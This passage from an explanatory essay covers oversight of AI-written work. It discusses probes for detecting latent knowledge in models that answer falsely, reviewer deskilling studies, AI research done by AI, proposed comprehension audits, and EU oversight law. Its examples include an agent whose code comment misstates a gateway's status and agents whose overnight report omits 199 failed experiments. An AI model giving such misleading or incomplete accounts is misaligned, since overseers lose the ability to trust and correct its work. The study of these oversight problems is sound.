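Other researchers have looked for true answers in the internal activity of language models. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method gives the model both versions and trains a small classifier, known as a probe, to turn its internal activity into two probabilities, p for the statement and n for the negation. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

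(p + n − 1)² + min(p, n)².

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is smallest when either probability is close to zero. The two terms total 0.01 if p is 0.9 and n is 0.1, and 0.25 if both are 0.5. The method doesn't need people to supply correct answers, so it has no human mistakes to copy. It was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly.

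But truth isn't the only property that fits the formula. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) added an invented character's opinion to each text. The probe often learned to detect that opinion instead of the truth. This is close to the human simulator's mistake, since the probe's output tracked what someone believed.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had more success using correct labels for easy questions. They trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever "Bob" appeared in a question. They then trained probes on easier questions without Bob, which the models answered truthfully, and tested the probes on harder questions with Bob. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, so the models still represented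 the right answers while giving wrong ones. The researchers had deliberately trained in these fairly simple mistakes and knew the correct answers, so the result doesn't show that a probe would work on a model that had learned to deceive in some unknown way.

Interest in such methods may grow as written reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI lists monitoring a model's internal activity among the alternatives it is investigating. In the payment example, a company could train a probe on programs that its engineers know to be running or switched off, then apply it to the agent's internal activity to check whether the gateway is running. If the agent had read the announcement, the probe might show that the gateway was off. But the comments in the code are up to date for most programs, so a probe that had learned only to detect what the comments say would do just as well in training, and would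 wrongly indicate that the gateway was running.

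## What happens when the shortages combine, as in AI research done by AI?

Easing one shortage can make another worse. Suppose the engineer reviewing the payment fix has 48 minutes and reads 15 lines a minute, so she has time to read all 600 lines. Her company then adds an AI critic to make up for gaps in her knowledge. The critic makes five comments, none of them about the signature check, and she needs four minutes to judge each. That leaves 28 minutes for her own reading, enough for 420 lines. If the four dangerous lines are among the other 180, she won't read them.

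The company could instead divide the change among three reviewers by subject, and each would finish in under 15 minutes. But the security specialist would get the signature check, while the person who knows the gateway is off would get the code that records payments. As in the drug-trial example, each reviewer would judge one part correctly and nobody would put the two facts together.

Leaving most reviews to AI saves time, but people who review less get less practice. In the earlier cost example, someone who recognised 80% of flaws was worth consulting whenever an output had more than a 1.25% chance of being flawed. If lack of practice halves that person's detection rate to 40%, the threshold doubles to 2.5%. A company that consults people only above the threshold will then send them fewer outputs, which gives them even less practice.

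### Does working with AI erode the skill to check it?

Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which Bodkin and colleagues cite. She wrote about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a person watches it and takes over when something goes wrong. People who only watch gradually lose the skills they need to take over, and handling an unusual failure requires more skill than routine operation. The first operators of an automated plant had also run it by hand, which their successors will never do. Bainbridge didn't test her argument experimentally, but recent studies have begun to test it with AI.

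In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short Trio tasks. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

The people with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, about 15% of the total, although the paper gives 17%. They weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill that reviewers need. Shen and Tamkin think the people without the assistant learned this skill by running into more errors and fixing them on their own.

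Scores also varied with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Mean time | Mean quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
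| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener learners. The experiment measured what people learned in about an hour. It didn't measure whether they lost existing skills, and nobody had to review AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because users have less to think about, but they didn't test this.

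Evidence about experienced people comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and an AI tool can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using such a tool on some days. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

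The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that other differences between the two groups of patients may still have affected the result. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they may have been more rushed in the second period. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it.

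A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of an AI tool (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3% before and 27.2% after. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant.

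The two results don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. The true effect could also be smaller than the Polish estimate. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% (margin of error 11% to 47%). For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp fell by 7% (margin of error from a 24% fall to a 12% rise). A fall of 11% to 24% would fit both studies, although one counted adenomas and the other polyps.

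The Polish study also doesn't show that doctors forgot what an adenoma looks like. Zhou and Pedersen et al. both mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when an AI tool was marking it. The doctors in the Polish study may have kept their skill but fallen out of the habit of searching. Losing either the skill or the habit would matter to a company whose staff work with an AI reviewer every day, even if the effect would wear off once they stopped.

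The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, recommends regular practice without AI, just as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. This takes time that a busy reviewer may not have. A company could provide some of this practice by having people review a random sample of what the AI reviewer has passed, which it should be doing anyway. Since most of that sample will be sound, the company would also need to plant some flaws so that reviewers can find out what they missed.

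### AI research as the hardest case

All three shortages occur together at the companies that build the leading models, as these companies increasingly use AI to do their research. Most public information about this comes from the companies and their employees, so the figures and remarks here, which Bodkin and colleagues collected, are self-reports.

Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises it, corrects its course and approves the result. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise, correct and approve the work without understanding the result.

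The company expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that human researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of model-driven work, and that he barely looks at raw code. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said staff had no real choice but to have one copy of GPT-6 Astra read what another had produced. roon thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

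According to accounts from both companies, people are reading less of what the models produce. But a few remarks don't show how most staff work. The companies also have a commercial reason to present their models as capable, and Selsam, who was writing about the risks of AI, had reason to stress what is going wrong.

An invented example shows how the shortages interact. Agents try 200 changes overnight to how a laboratory trains its models, and in the morning they report one that improved the test scores.

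- Volume: spending ten minutes on each of the 200 experiments would take a researcher 33 hours.
- Context: the report doesn't mention the other 199. If none of the changes has any real effect but each has a 5% chance of appearing to help, about ten will appear to help by luck. A researcher who doesn't know how many changes the agents tried can't allow for this.
- Competence: it takes rare expertise to judge whether an improvement in a small model will carry over to a large one. Researchers may lose that expertise if they stop running experiments themselves.

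A complete log would supply the missing context, but it could take days to read, and an AI's summary of it might leave out something important. Mistakes here can also be expensive. Bodkin and colleagues note that a flaw that gets into a trained model may be hard to detect, and that correcting it means training the model again.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a limit based on what people understand. In a comprehension audit, independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of research, and the company has to stop using the work if those people can't explain it. The audit works roughly like this:

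1. Auditors spend weeks learning about the company's systems and then follow its research. They can be outsiders with long-term access or an internal audit team.
2. They choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. One contribution may include many pull requests, or the work of hundreds of agents running at once.
3. They study it, then give the people who directed the work and accepted its results short notice of a meeting.
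4. At the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, they ask what the contribution does, why its designers built it that way, what it depends on and how it could fail. People can use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer the questions.
5. The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.

At least one person must have a thorough answer to each important question about the design, the code or the process, though no one has to know everything. The auditors expect people to know the findings and analyses well. They also consider whether people understood the work when they approved it, not just whether they have studied it since. For the payment fix, an auditor might ask which program checks the signatures of messages sent to the new address, and how the team knows that the program is running. A team that had relied on the agent's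 comment couldn't answer the second question.

Auditors would choose some contributions to audit because they are important or new, or because people seem to have given them little attention. They would pick others at random to measure how common failures are. If people don't understand a quarter of contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if they don't understand 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

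After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the contribution, including internal releases, until the team fixes the problem and the auditors confirm the fix. If failures recur or affect critical systems, the responsible unit loses permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions normally stay in place during the appeal.

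Bodkin and colleagues respond to several objections:

- Nobody fully understands why large models behave as they do. The audit therefore doesn't require people to explain this, only to understand what they built, how they tested it and what they found.
- Auditors may go easy on a company that pays them or gives them access. Bodkin and colleagues recommend independent oversight of the auditors and, ideally, a legal requirement under which the company can't choose its own auditor.
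- Teams may study just before the meeting or secretly use AI. Short notice and unscripted follow-up questions make this harder.
- Companies may use the audit to blame employees for systems that nobody could understand. Responsibility is therefore collective, and a failure must not affect anyone's performance review.
- Competition may lead companies to weaken the audits. Bodkin and colleagues think common standards that governments enforce would be the best protection.

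The concern about secret AI use is realistic. When Shen and Tamkin ran early versions of their experiment online, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Cheating should be harder in a live conversation than in an online quiz. The promise not to blame individuals is harder to keep, since a team whose poor answers delay a major release will probably face consequences even if nobody mentions it in a performance review.

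Passing an audit also doesn't mean the work is correct. The auditors don't count an error of scientific judgment as a failure of comprehension, so a team can pass even if it draws the wrong conclusion from an experiment it fully understands. The audits mainly limit volume, because a company that wants to avoid failures must either produce less or spend more time understanding what it produces.

No company has tried comprehension audits yet, so nobody knows whether two auditors would give the same grade or whether the grades would predict anything. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits at a leading AI company. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (some 45 per audit) and 150 hours of the company's, plus the work of training the auditors and giving them access. They acknowledge that finding no gaps in understanding could mean either that the staff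 understand their work well or that the audit can't detect when they don't.

### The case for ending human code review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same problem. He argues that AI agents can now do everything human review is for (finding defects, enforcing a consistent style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team informed) faster and more cheaply. An agent can consult the whole file, its tests, its history and its documentation, while a human reviewer often reads only the changed lines. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working time on review. If AI writes the code and people still have to approve it, he expects approval to become a formality that gives false assurance.

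Bodkin and colleagues agree that approval without understanding is meaningless. But they think people should remain responsible for understanding AI research until someone can show that AI review is adequate.

Monperrus presents no new experiment, and much of his evidence concerns agents' ability to fix software problems, which is a different task from catching another agent's mistakes. Even the best AI reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong Django patches that had passed ordinary tests. To reduce such misses, Monperrus proposes requiring several independent agents to agree and having agents say when they are unsure. Both would help somewhat, but the nine AI judges in Kohli's test were equivalent to only about two independent ones, and agents' stated confidence is a weak guide to when they are wrong.

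His position is more moderate than his title suggests. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of design, and code for which a named person is legally accountable. A change to how a laboratory trains its models would presumably need that approval. The two sides therefore disagree more about ordinary software, which the audits aren't designed for, than about AI research.

But if people review only the risky and unusual changes, they get little practice on routine ones. Like Bainbridge's operators, they would have to take over when the situation is hardest. Monperrus recommends pair programming and mentoring to replace the informal learning that review provides. These may help, but neither gives people regular practice at finding flaws in finished work.

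### What EU law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants.

Article 14 requires providers to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and generally to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

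The requirement for competence and training addresses the shortage of competence most directly. The rules on interpreting outputs and keeping logs provide some context, but mostly about the system rather than the person or case it assesses. Neither article limits how many outputs one person reviews or sets a minimum time for each. "Support" could include enough time for review, but the Act doesn't specify how much that is.

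Gaube and colleagues stress that overseers need both the understanding to recognise when to intervene and the power to do so. A law can guarantee the power more easily than the understanding. According to the World Economic Forum article, the Act largely assumes that people's competence stays stable relative to what the AI can do, but overseers may lose skills as the system takes over their work.

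These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

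Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. A company can't avoid this restriction by having someone approve the result without really reviewing it. Regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the system and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

Ordinary software development and AI research are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. So even once Articles 14 and 26 apply, they generally won't require anyone at an AI laboratory to understand the code its agents write.
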